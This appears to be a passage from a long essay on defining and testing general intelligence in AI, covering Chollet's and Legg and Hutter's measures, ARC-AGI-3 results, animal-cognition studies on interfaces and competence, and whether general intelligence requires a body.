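Chollet averages this over the tasks in the range and over the different ways training might go. He measures G, P and E by comparing the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do various jobs. There is no general method for calculating these lengths, so the formula is more useful for thinking about tests than for scoring them.

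Under Chollet's measure, a system that can already do a task scores almost nothing for it, because G is close to zero. Slow learners also score lower. If one pupil understands after ten lessons and another needs a hundred, the measure counts ten lessons for the first and a hundred for the second, even if both sat through the whole course.

The Yudkowsky and Soares supplement has an example that the formula can make more precise. Alice learns her way around town by memorising each route she needs, while Beth studies a map. Suppose Alice knows 40 routes and Beth has driven only five. Alice is well ahead if we count skills. Beth can get to places she has never been, but Chollet's measure attributes much of that ability to the map, which counts as prior knowledge. A fair comparison would move both to a second town where neither has a map.

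The second town has 20 places worth visiting and so 190 pairs of places. The task is to drive by a sensible route between any two. Somebody has to show Alice all 190 routes. Beth needs to see only 19, from her new house to each of the other places, because she builds up a picture of the layout and works out the remaining 171 routes herself. Both end up with exactly the same skill. Taking routes as a rough stand-in for information, and setting S and v at 1 and P at 0, the scores come out like this:

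| | Routes known in the old town | Routes shown in the new town | E | G | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 40 | 190 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Beth | 5 | 19 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |

Alice scores zero, however well she drives, because she never had to go beyond what somebody showed her. That is harsh, since memorising 190 routes is a kind of learning, and any real person would fall somewhere between Alice and Beth. But the ranking seems right, because if both moved to a third town, Beth would know her way around better after a week.

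The formula's weakness is v, which depends on someone's judgment about which tasks are worth learning. Chollet acknowledges that this judgment is subjective and proposes using the tasks that matter to people. That still leaves open whether driving and cooking are among them, which is the original question of definition.

### Where driving and coffee fall on the scale

Chollet also sorts systems by how different a new situation can be before they fail.

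| Level | What the system can handle | Chollet's example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases worked out in advance | A noughts-and-crosses program that goes through every position |
| Local ("robustness") | New cases of a familiar task | A program that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad ("flexibility") | Surprises anywhere within one wide field | A level-5 self-driving car, or a robot that passes the coffee test |
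| Extreme | Entirely new tasks in unfamiliar fields | People, and possibly some other species |

He reserves the word "generality" for the extreme level, applied to the range of tasks that people deal with. "Universality" would go further and cover any task one could practically tackle in our universe, but he doesn't think that is a reasonable goal.

By Chollet's standard, the two most popular physical tests of AGI, driving and making coffee, both fall one level below generality. A car that could drive anywhere would have to handle situations its makers never foresaw, but all of them would involve driving. MIRI's suggestion that a robot able to make coffee in a stranger's house might count as generally intelligent is too generous by Chollet's standard for the same reason. However, a system that could learn entirely new tasks across the human range ought to be able to learn to drive if it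 had a car to control.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

An older measure goes in the opposite direction and covers everything. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and boiled them down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Shane Legg is the same researcher who suggested the term AGI, and Marcus Hutter works on the mathematics of ideal learning machines. They turned their sentence into a formula:

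Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π (pi) is the agent, which could be a program, an animal or a person pushing buttons. Υ (upsilon) is its universal intelligence. Each μ (mu) is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions and gives out rewards, such as a game or a maze. V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, which is capped at 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so K is small for simple environments and large for complicated ones. Σ means adding up the results over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward stays within that limit.

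The term 2^(−K) sets how much each environment counts, and every extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight. One that takes 10 bits counts for about a thousandth, and one that takes 30 bits for about a billionth. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification, and the choice of weighting has large effects. Description lengths also depend on the programming language. Legg and Hutter expect the difference to be small, but a difference of 20 bits would change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

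The formula does give narrow machines low scores. Deep Blue would earn a high reward at chess and almost none elsewhere, so its total would be very low. A very simple program that tries actions and records which ones earn rewards would score higher, because it would do slightly better than chance almost everywhere. Engineers also can't prepare a machine separately for infinitely many environments, but they could prepare it for the simplest few billion, which carry most of the weight. In principle, that preparation could still produce a good score.

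Legg and Hutter's definition hardly involves a body. The agent receives observations and rewards and sends out actions, all of which are symbols in the formula. Legg and Hutter give "left", "right", "up" and "down" as an example of a set of actions, and "cold", "warm" and "hot" as observations. Legs, wheels and a keyboard are all ways of sending symbols. They write that the definition is "very general in terms of which sensors or actuators the agent ...".

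Legg and Hutter's formula ignores how long the agent spends thinking, which matters a good deal at a busy junction. The agent and the environment take turns, so the environment waits for as long as the agent needs. Legg and Hutter don't consider that a serious restriction, and one could represent a moving car by having the agent send "no change" many times a second, but thinking time would still not count. A real kitchen would also take so many bits to describe that the formula would give it practically no weight.

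People may not do very well on this measure either. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the human brain processes information from human sense organs, and they wonder whether some learning programs might score about as high as people. That would be an odd result for a definition of general intelligence that started from what psychologists say about people. Chollet concludes that a useful measure has to use human tasks as its frame of reference.

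### Are people too specialised to be general?

In February 2026, LeCun and three colleagues expanded on his objection to the word "general" in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say that people can't perceive how specialised evolution has made them. One of their examples is Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history. They say he is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't hard to write a program that plays far better.

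They would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning an AI that can adapt to outperform people at anything people can do, and to do useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. They admit that this is close to Chollet's definition, but they object to calling it general and don't want human performance as the standard.

An advantage of measuring speed of learning is that it is one quantity researchers can keep measuring as the tasks change, whereas a list of things an AI should be able to do never ends. But speed alone doesn't control for preparation. If a robot's makers installed driving software the night before the test, the robot would appear to learn to drive in a minute. Chollet includes P to account for such preparation. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful, so their proposal has the same weakness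 as his.

Goldfeder and colleagues also answer Hassabis's charge, which Elon Musk supported, that LeCun confuses general with universal intelligence. They say that people have neither kind. They define universal intelligence as acting well in every computable environment, which nobody does. And even if a brain could in theory learn anything computable, a real brain has limited memory, time and attention, so it can deal with only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

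That is a good answer to Hassabis, but it does little to weaken the ordinary claim that people are general compared with bees and chess programs. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna, but they can also swim across lakes and climb Everest, and an athlete still counts as fit despite being unable to survive on Venus. He says that human abilities are general only in a limited sense, which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms. It isn't one, because an ability can cover a wide range of tasks without covering every possible task.

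### Does the No Free Lunch theorem help?

The more technical argument relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 and LeCun had already cited. Under the theorem, no method beats the others on average over every possible problem, and Goldfeder and colleagues conclude from this that a truly general system isn't feasible.

A simple example shows how a result like this can be true. Suppose a program sees seven binary digits and has to guess the eighth. The 256 possible eight-digit strings form pairs that differ only in the last digit, so every method of guessing is right exactly half the time when averaged over all 256. A program that continues the pattern in 0101010 by guessing 1 does no better on average than one that always guesses 0.

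The result depends on counting every string equally. Most long strings have no pattern, so an average over all of them mostly describes a world in which past observations don't help predict the future. No person could learn to drive in that world, and no bee could learn where the flowers are. Real roads and kitchens are full of regularities. Chollet points out that the tasks relevant to our universe, with its particular laws of physics, aren't spread evenly over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter don't weight environments evenly either, which is why their simple trial-and-error program can score higher than one that acts at random.

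The theorem shows that every learner needs assumptions about the world, which nobody in this dispute denies. But it allows a broad learner to do as well as a specialist on the problems people care about. A method that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others, but those others can all be patternless problems that no one will ever meet.

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy would have almost none to devote to each of infinitely many tasks. This would be a problem for a machine that had to learn everything in advance, but an adaptable machine can wait to learn a task until it needs to. Similarly, a person who could learn any of a thousand trades only has to put time into the one they take up.

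Their practical evidence is better. Training one system on several tasks at once can make it worse at each, because the tasks compete for the same capacity. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, succeeded by concentrating on a single problem. They say an AI that folded both proteins and laundry would be unlikely to beat the specialists at either. The history of AlphaGo suggests the opposite, since a method first developed for Go later beat the specialised chess programs.

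Both kinds of evidence make sense if one separates the learner from what it learns, as Chollet does explicitly. He attributes skill to the "skill programs" that an intelligent system produces, and intelligence to the system itself. One learner could produce a specialist for proteins and another for laundry. A superhuman adaptable intelligence, able to adapt to anything people can do, would be general in this sense, so Goldfeder and colleagues are mostly rejecting the word "general".

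### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of adaptability. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its newest test, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), consists of 135 small computer games, 110 of which are kept private. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo moves and, in some games, click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the aim. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the designers tried to make each one different from the others and from existing video games.

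The foundation says that humans can solve all of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. A typical person might not finish every one. An AI's score on each level is the number of moves a good human player took divided by the number the AI took, squared. An AI that needs twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. There is no limit on how long the AI can think between moves.

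In March 2026 the best score was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra got a standard score of 62.7% on the same 55 private games.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard set-up lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning, 37 points higher than in the standard set-up. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software for the higher score. But as ARC Prize describes it, the software supplied memory and no advice about the games. Human players also keep their memories between moves, so the higher score may be the fairer comparison with a person. The gap is a good example of an interface hiding competence in a test with no physical difficulty.

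It is unclear how much of the rise from 0.5% came from preparation. The foundation believes that developers had, deliberately or not, trained their models so heavily on puzzles like those in its two earlier tests that the models no longer needed to adapt much. During one check, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the tests' number code for colours, although nobody had mentioned the code or the test. The foundation also found that software tailored to a few public games could raise Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game while leaving it at 0% on another.

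*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) shows how much deliberate preparation can achieve. For a contest based on the test, Frieder built a system around an open model and ran it for nine hours on a single graphics card, without internet access. It scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard, which Frieder credits to many separate design and training choices. But the system still had to work out each game by testing guesses about the rules and recording in its own files what it had confirmed or ruled out. Preparation had made it better at adapting to this kind of game, without giving it stored answers.

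There are good reasons to think that Astra adapted as well. Its scores come from private games deliberately made different from the public ones. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. Astra needs fewer moves than a typical person but costs far more. The run that scored 99.9% cost almost $19,000, or about $340 per game, for games that mostly take people a few minutes.

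This is strong evidence of what Chollet calls broad generalization, within turn-based puzzles. It doesn't establish that the same system could learn entirely different kinds of task. The foundation says it aims to measure the "residual gap" between AI and AGI, which it calls a moving target that will need new versions of the test. A perfect score would therefore be a reason to write a harder test, and wouldn't prove that anyone had built AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) likewise calls success on the test impressive but no proof of AGI. He says the key question is how robust Astra's rule-building is, and he expects trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

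An experiment from November supports him so far. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, a failure that the lack of a body can't explain.

### Is a slow learner less intelligent?

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus hold that generality means being able to adapt to new situations. On that view, mastering a thousand subjects through enormous amounts of training doesn't show that a system is general. Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence, reply that learning slowly doesn't make a system less intelligent.

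Chen and his colleagues have a point about abilities already acquired. If one student becomes fluent in Spanish in six months and another takes three years, an employer who needs a translator has no reason to prefer the faster learner, but one who expects to need a different language every year has a strong reason to. Legg and Hutter noticed that disagreements like this depend on the time scale chosen. Someone who copes with a hard problem at once may only be experienced, and someone who copes with it eventually may only have been patient enough to try millions of answers. Legg and Hutter place intelligence in between, in learning as fast as the problem allows.

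Chollet's formula counts slow learning against a system by definition, so Chen and his colleagues can't accept it as it stands. They could accept a weaker version that defines generality as the range of things a system can learn within some reasonable limit and treats speed as a separate virtue. That seems the better use of the word, because it includes a person who learns everything at half the usual pace but excludes a machine that needs a new team of engineers for every task.

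Language models also make it hard to say what "slow" means. They take in far more text during training than any person could read, and then a model like Astra learns a new game in fewer moves than a person. Chollet would count the training among its priors, but only the part that is relevant to the game. Practice on a million similar puzzles would therefore lower Astra's measured adaptability far more than reading a library of history. Outsiders know little about which puzzles it practised on, so they can't calculate its adaptability precisely.

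Learning a skill is also different from retaining it. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. A system that worked out a new game in the morning but had to start again in the afternoon would be adaptable but unable to retain what it learned, whereas teenagers don't have to relearn how to drive each day.

### Does the new task have to be physical?

Adaptability does not by definition require a body. Beth's talent for learning the layout of a town would be just as real if she explored it in a computer game. Chollet's formalism, like Legg and Hutter's, describes a system that receives situations and sends back responses, and he mentions an animal's senses and muscles as one possible case. He also considers babies' inborn reflexes too specific to interest anyone building human-like intelligence, unless they want to build an artificial human body.

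ARC-AGI-3 is designed to exclude physical difficulty. Its games wait for the player's next move, so they don't test reflexes, and they have only a few controls, so using them isn't the hard part. That is sensible in a test of reasoning. But the ARC Prize Foundation's own definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire, which includes driving, cooking and playing the violin, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would leave those skills untested.

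Goldfeder and colleagues object to one of Hassabis's definitions of AGI because its restriction to cognitive tasks seems to leave out physical ones such as walking. Their proposal requires an AI that can adapt to beat people at anything people can do, which must include folding laundry, but they also say that the AI that folds laundry shouldn't be the one that works on proteins. These claims are consistent only if the thing that adapts is a learner, or a collection of systems, that produces specialists as needed. Such a learner would have to be able to acquire physical skills even if most of its specialists did no physical tasks.

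Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect physical and mental learning to go together. He suggests that steering a ship, working in a smithy and fighting with a spear may all depend on planning in stages and correcting movements along the way, though they would have looked like quite different talents to an ancient Greek. A brain that is better at those things would be better at all three tasks. People tend to overlook what these tasks share because they see only the surface differences. If he is right, a system that learns problems on paper quickly but can't learn any physical task is probably missing something that would matter elsewhere too. This makes physical learning evidence of general ability, but it gives no reason to write physical skill into the definition, and Yudkowsky allows that some tasks have specialised solutions that share very little with anything else.

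If "general" means able to learn new tasks, a fair physical test would give a system a body or vehicle it had never controlled, allow it about as much practice as a person gets, and record how well it did. A finished self-driving car doesn't provide that test, because it shows what its engineers achieved over many years. Testers would also have to check that a poor result wasn't caused by the interface, as it partly was for Astra on a simple grid of coloured cells. A system that passed would have shown that it could adapt to more than games and paperwork. People who use "AGI" for cognitive work alone could still reasonably call a system general if it had never had the chance to take the test, though it would have shown adaptability over a narrower range.

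## What do animals show about intelligence in a limited body?

A dolphin cannot drive a car. Its flippers couldn't turn the steering wheel and it has no feet for the pedals, so it would fail a driving test however clever it was. Someone could defend a language model in the same way, and the argument is easier to check in steps:

1. A candidate that has no way of working a car's controls will fail a driving test whatever its mind is like.
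2. A result that would have been the same whether or not a mind had some ability is no evidence about that ability.
3. So a dolphin's failure to drive is no evidence about its intelligence.
4. A language model with no vehicle to control is in the same position as the dolphin.
5. So the model's failure to drive is no evidence about its intelligence either.

The argument removes one reason for thinking that a dolphin or a language model couldn't drive with suitable controls, but it doesn't show that either could.

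In most real tests the candidate can use the controls, but badly. The more likely a capable candidate would be to fail too, the less a failure should count. The figures below are invented and assume even odds, before the test, that the candidate can learn to drive.

| Controls | Capable candidate fails | Incapable candidate fails | Chance it is capable, after a fail | Chance it is capable, after a pass |
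|---|---|---|---|---|
| None it can use | 100% | 100% | 50% | No candidate passes |
| Awkward | 70% | 95% | 42% | 86% |
| Suitable | 20% | 95% | 17% | 94% |

A failure should hardly change anyone's mind unless the controls are suitable. Passing is strong evidence either way, provided the controls don't make it easy to pass by luck.

### When a new test changed the verdict

Elephants have large brains and use tools, mostly to care for their skin, but they used to do badly in experiments on sudden problem-solving. In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) tested three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington. The researchers put fruit out of reach beyond the bars and gave the elephants bamboo sticks. None of the elephants tried to get the fruit with a stick, though they used the sticks to scratch themselves and prise at the doors.

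The researchers then moved outdoors and hung fruit from a cable. They left out more sticks and something to stand on: a plastic cube for Kandula, a seven-year-old male elephant, and a metal tub for the two females. For six sessions Kandula sniffed and reached for the fruit. In two he moved the cube, but never towards the food. In the seventh he rolled the cube under the fruit, put his front feet on it and took the food. The next day he used the cube nine times, once to reach blossom on a tree. Later he fetched it from a passageway, where it was out of sight from the yard. When the researchers took it away, he stood on a tractor tyre, and then on a large ball.

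Foerder and colleagues think the sticks were an unfair test. An elephant finds food with the tip of its trunk, which is as sensitive as a human fingertip and has an excellent sense of smell. Gripping a stick curls the tip backwards and may close it, so the elephant can no longer smell or feel what it is reaching for. The best evidence is that Kandula had both sticks and a cube in his yard but used only the cube to get food. The researchers didn't test the explanation directly, for example with a tool that left the tip of the trunk free.

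The new test also helped only one of the three elephants, Kandula. The two females had 28 sessions between them and never moved the tub, although trainers had taught them to stand on it and to push large objects. One of them, Kandula's mother, had moved things to stand on when she was young. Kandula's success shows that an elephant can solve the problem, but it doesn't explain why the other two failed. Whether his solution counts as "insight" depends on the definition. *The irreconcilability of insight* collects definitions from animal studies, and they range from a sudden new solution to a spontaneous combination of things the animal already knew how to do.

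The primatologist Frans de Waal's 2016 book *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart Animals Are?* describes many such cases, including that of gibbons, which seemed less intelligent than other apes because they didn't pull in food with strings that lay on a flat surface. Gibbons have long, hook-like hands suited to swinging through trees, and they can barely pick up anything lying flat. When Benjamin Beck raised the strings to shoulder height, the gibbons solved the problem. De Waal reminded experimenters that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He is right about tests that don't suit an animal's body, but repeated failure on a test that does is some reason to doubt the animal's intelligence.

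### Firestone's rules for comparing people with machines

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) proposed treating machines as psychologists treat babies and chimpanzees. It started from the distinction between competence and performance, which the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in the 1960s. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) has since applied that distinction to language models.

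Babies drop their favourite toys as if they had no idea what would happen. LeCun describes this as how babies learn about gravity, but Firestone suggests that they may just have poor control of their hands. To test what babies expect without relying on their hands, psychologists put on a puppet show for them. The babies stared longer when an object floated in mid-air than when it rested on a surface, which suggests that they already expected unsupported things to fall.

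A fairer test can also confirm that a difference is real. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that might be because of the shape of their vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee raised in a human family. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so Firestone thinks we can be more confident that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

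He draws three rules from experiments on programs that recognise images:

- **Give the machine human limits.** Tiny changes to a picture can make a program mistake a cat for a dog, although people see no difference. When researchers had to fool programs that saw through a simulated human retina, the changes they needed made the cat look like a dog to people too, at least in a brief glimpse.
- **Give people the machine's limits.** One program labelled a meaningless pattern of stripes "crossword puzzle". It had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people who had to choose from the same kind of list agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict.
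- **Adapt the task when identical treatment would be unfair.** People recognise a cropped photograph well until the crop reaches a certain size and then suddenly can't, whereas programs seemed to get worse gradually. But researchers had chosen the crops to suit people. With crops chosen to suit the programs, the programs showed a sudden drop as well.

Some failures remained after this treatment. Nine image-recognition networks did little better than guessing at judging whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone couldn't find a limit on their input or output that would explain it. Those networks are long out of date, but researchers still use the method. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites work by Hu and Frank showing that incidental demands of a task can hide what a language model can do. The standard set-up of ARC-AGI-3 probably hid Astra's abilities in this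 way.

The third rule is the hardest to apply to physical tasks, because testers who are allowed to keep adapting a task can change it until almost anything passes. Experiments in which animals control vehicles show how far such adaptation can go.

### Animals at the controls

Crawford, Knouse and colleagues (2020), in *Enriched environment exposure accelerates rodent driving skills*, taught rats to drive a car made from a clear plastic food container on wheels, with three copper bars inside. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a rat that put its paws on a bar completed an electrical circuit and sent the car left, right or straight ahead, and the car stopped when the rat let go. The rats trained for weeks. Lambert (2025), in *Illuminating the Shadows of Neuroscience*, writes that students used rewards to teach them to approach the car, then to steer it to a goal, where they got a piece of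 sweet cereal. The distances grew longer over time.

The study used 17 rats, according to the University of Richmond (2019), where the team worked. Rats that lived with interesting objects around them learned to drive better than rats from standard laboratory cages. The university's announcement says the rats from standard cages failed their driving test, while the paper's abstract claims only that the other group's learning was "more robust". This comparison used only males, and Good Morning America reported that 11 of the 17 rats were male, so the sample was small, with at most 11 animals.

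Both groups of rats had the same kind of paws and used the same car. A tester who saw only the rats from standard cages might have blamed their bodies or brains for poor driving that was at least partly due to their dull housing. The successful rats learned to steer one small car towards food in an enclosure with no traffic. That is a real skill, but it doesn't show whether a rat could learn to handle a different vehicle, let alone cope with a junction.

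Goldfish have learned to drive a vehicle on land, though their bodies are even less suited to steering one. In *From fish out of water to new insights on navigation mechanisms*, Givon, Samina and colleagues (2022) put each of six goldfish in a water tank on wheels. A camera above the tank tracked the fish, and whenever the fish swam up to a wall of the tank and faced outwards, motors drove the tank in that direction. The fish earned a food pellet each time the vehicle touched a pink board on the wall of a three-by-four-metre arena. They had half-hour sessions three times a week, and as training went on they reached the board more often and by more direct routes.

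The researchers checked that the fish hadn't just memorised movements. Fish still found the board from new starting points, and extra boards in other colours didn't distract them. When the researchers moved the board to the opposite wall, a fish first went back to the old place several times, then headed for the new one. By the third trial it drove straight to the new place.

Givon and colleagues point out that the fish had to cope with delayed steering and a view of the room distorted by water and plastic. But the vehicle made the task much easier in other ways. The fish steered by swimming towards its target, as fish normally do. A computer stopped the vehicle from going within 20 centimetres of an obstacle, so the fish never had to avoid a crash. The board was visible from everywhere, and the researchers acknowledge that heading straight for it was enough. A few lines of code that turned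 the vehicle towards anything pink would also have passed, and would have done better than the fish when the board moved. The fish's mistake is more informative than its success, because it shows that the fish had learned where in the room the food was.

*Whole Body Motor Adaptation in Goldfish Using Fish Operated Vehicle* (Liu, Givon and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptability more directly. The main version of the experiment began with 12 goldfish, but three died during the first stage and one never learned to drive well enough. The other eight learned, and the researchers then rotated the steering by 45 degrees, so that a fish heading for the target sent the vehicle off to the right. The fish's success fell from about 3.2 attempts out of six to 1.9, then recovered to about 3.4 over 15 sessions. When the researchers restored normal steering, the fish tended to err in the opposite direction,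 which suggests they had learned a new rule, although the estimate of this error is uncertain. When the rotation returned, they started slightly better than before but didn't clearly show the faster relearning often seen in mammals. Correcting for a vehicle that veers to one side may resemble swimming in a current, so the task may not have been entirely new to them.

The eight successful fish took a median of 24 sessions to learn the normal steering, with six attempts per session and a limit of three minutes per attempt. That is at most about seven hours of driving, roughly a third of the practice time LeCun gives for a 17-year-old learning to drive. Hours of practice mean very little unless we also know what the learner had to be able to do at the end, so this comparison doesn't show that goldfish learn to drive faster than people.

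Pigs found their controls harder to use. Croney and Boysen (2021), in *Acquisition of a Joystick-Operated Video Task by Pigs (Sus scrofa)*, trained four pigs to push a joystick with their snouts to move a cursor to a target at the edge of a screen. After two weeks with a dummy joystick, two Yorkshire pigs practised for about 12 weeks, until they were too big for the pen. Two micro pigs continued for 15 months. In the hardest condition, only one of the four edges was a target, so a pig pushing at random would be right 25% of the time. In their last 50 trials in this condition, Ivory chose correctly 76% of the time, Hamlet 48%, Omelet 42% and Ebony 34%.

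All four scores are better than chance, but Ebony's is only slightly better. He hit every target on the left and missed every target on the right. The joystick stood a few centimetres from the right-hand side of the pen, which left little room to move that way. The lack of room can't fully explain his misses, because Ivory used the same equipment and hit 85% of the targets on the right.

None of the pigs met the standard that researchers had set for monkeys and chimpanzees. Croney and Boysen can't tell whether the pigs didn't fully understand the task or understood it but struggled physically, since they were long-sighted and often had to look at the screen, push the joystick and then look again. The Yorkshire pigs found left and right especially difficult because pigs are used to moving their heads up and down when they root in the ground. They often turned side-on to the screen so that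 they could reach those targets with a movement they found easier. That looks like a sensible way to handle a badly designed interface, but the score doesn't reflect it.

Croney and Boysen recommended touchscreens for future work, but *A Touchscreen Device for Behavioral Testing in Pigs* reports new difficulties. The pigs swiped at buttons designed to be pressed and released, and they broke the first device by rooting at it.

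### How an AI differs from a dolphin

Engineers can connect an AI to a car or a robot, and some already do. The fourth step of the argument then fails, because the AI no longer lacks the physical means to act, as a dolphin without hands does. A blurred camera or a slow connection might still explain a bad result, just as poor eyesight might explain the pigs' scores, but engineers can look for those specific faults and fix them. If the AI still fails after that, it is like Nim, who had a way to use language and didn't master it. Until an AI has been connected to a car, its ability to drive should be treated as unknown and not counted as a pass.

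People readily excuse a dolphin for being unable to drive because they have seen it swim. Its mind evolved to run its body, and it chases fish and avoids obstacles at speed, so there is plenty of evidence that it can sense and move in real time. We have no comparable evidence of physical competence for a language model that fails to drive.

The goldfish came to the vehicle with a brain that could already steer a body towards food. A language model comes to its first robot with nothing comparable, so it seems harsh to expect it to do well at once. But this lack is still a gap in the model's competence, unlike the elephant's blocked trunk, which is an obstacle outside the mind. Firestone's example of a real gap in competence is an English speaker who hears Mandarin perfectly well but doesn't understand it. A model that has good controls but doesn't know how to use them is in the same situation.

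But the English speaker could learn Mandarin, and that ability to learn is what matters if "general" means adaptable. A model that fails at its first attempt has shown only that it doesn't have the skill yet. It would be much stronger evidence against its generality if it didn't improve after as much practice as a person would need.

Success at a physical task should be interpreted as carefully as failure. Six goldfish learned to drive a vehicle, but this didn't show that they were generally intelligent, because the vehicle suited them and the task was narrow. An AI that learned to steer one car round one car park wouldn't have shown general intelligence either. Anyone who uses the dolphin example to excuse an AI's failures should also accept the goldfish example as a reason to discount its easier successes.

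### What a fair physical test would hold constant

The simplest way to make the interface fair is to give it to a person as well. A beginner could drive the car by teleoperation, controlling it from another room through its cameras and controls. The person should have the same pictures and delay as the AI, and no sense of the car's movement. If beginners can learn under those conditions, the car's equipment is good enough and doesn't explain an AI's failure to learn. If experienced drivers can't manage either, we can conclude very little from the AI's failure. *Comparing driving behavior of humans and autonomous driving*, a study that used a professional racing simulator, cites the similar principle that the setting should even out innate differences between people and machines.

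Some adaptation would still be reasonable. It makes no difference to intelligence whether a driver turns a wheel or sends a number for the steering angle. But the interface should only translate the candidate's decisions, never make them. A good check is to connect a very simple program, such as one that heads for anything pink, through the same interface. If the program passes, either the test was too easy or the interface made the decisions.

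Experience is harder to equalise. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that drivers looking out for pedestrians can't set aside everything else they know about them, while a program trained to spot pedestrians may know nothing else. A 17-year-old has also spent years walking, cycling and sitting in the passenger seat. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of driving, and possibly on driving videos. No test can remove all this experience, but testers could make prior knowledge of cars less useful by changing the steering for everyone, as Liu and colleagues did for the goldfish. They could then give people and machines the same number of hours and compare how quickly each improves.

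The AI and the human learner should also get the same help and the same amount of time. If automatic braking protects the AI, it should protect the human too, and if an instructor corrects one of them, the other should also have an instructor. Traffic requires quick decisions, but testers could run the course at walking pace as well as at normal speed to measure understanding separately from speed. A model that passes only at walking pace understands the task but can't yet do it fast enough.

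The human scores in a test of AI should come from real people. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging animals and machines against an inflated idea of what humans can do. LeCun's example of a ten-year-old who can do household tasks the first time someone asks may partly reflect this habit. Liu and colleagues counted the goldfish that never learned to drive as well as those that did, and the human scores should likewise include teenagers who still stall the car after 20 hours of practice.

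## Can someone who cannot move be generally intelligent?

Some people can't drive because they can't press a pedal or hold a steering wheel. We don't take this as a sign of low intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to today's language models, which they think already have general intelligence. They answer the objection that the models have no bodies by arguing that motor capabilities are "separable from general intelligence", and that critics seem to demand a body only when the candidate is an AI.

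They give three cases. The physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, yet his physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. People would also credit intelligence to a bodiless alien that communicated by radio, or to a brain kept alive in a vat. Johnson, in an article about the essay for the University of California, adds the octopus, which can control its eight arms independently. People's inability to do this doesn't count against their intelligence.

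The alien and the brain in a vat are imaginary, and anyone who describes them assumes from the start that they are intelligent. They show that a mind without a body is not a contradiction, which matters for the definition of AGI, but they can't show how such a mind would come about. The brain presumably grew inside somebody's skull, or else someone feeds it signals that imitate a body. Hawking is a real example, but he developed motor neurone disease as a student, after a childhood of normal movement. His case shows that a mind can survive the loss of movement, but not whether it could have formed without movement.

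Chen and colleagues also mention an entity that answers any question accurately but never acts. The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected, in a comment on Daily Nous, that a large enough lookup table could pass any test taken through a keyboard without being intelligent. This is a fair warning against judging minds by their answers alone, and Chollet made much the same point about video games. But a table could also store movements for a robot, so the objection is no special reason to require a body for general intelligence.

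### Two replies from readers

Will Conner, a reader of Daily Nous, quoted and criticised the passage about bodies in a comment on the site's post about the essay. Another reader, Daniel Story, raised a different objection. Both found real weaknesses, although these were quick reactions. Conner describes himself as a novice, and Story says he read the article quickly.

Conner says that people who think general intelligence requires a body think so because a general intelligence has to get feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it, not because they believe flesh is special. He also accuses Chen and colleagues of switching between "intelligence" and "general intelligence", since we might call the alien intelligent without thinking it general. He considers it illegitimate to compare Hawking to a brain in a vat, because Hawking was an embodied human being who pursued his own goals.

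Conner is right about Hawking. His point about feedback is a better argument than the one Chen and colleagues answered, but it doesn't support a requirement for physical skill, because a body is only one source of feedback. The alien gets replies to its messages, and a program that writes code can run it, read the error message and try again. Conner's argument would count against a system that answered questions and never found out whether it was right. Chen and colleagues could fix the slide between terms by supposing that the alien is as broad as a person in everything except movement. The dispute would then be about whether movement is part of the breadth that general intelligence requires.

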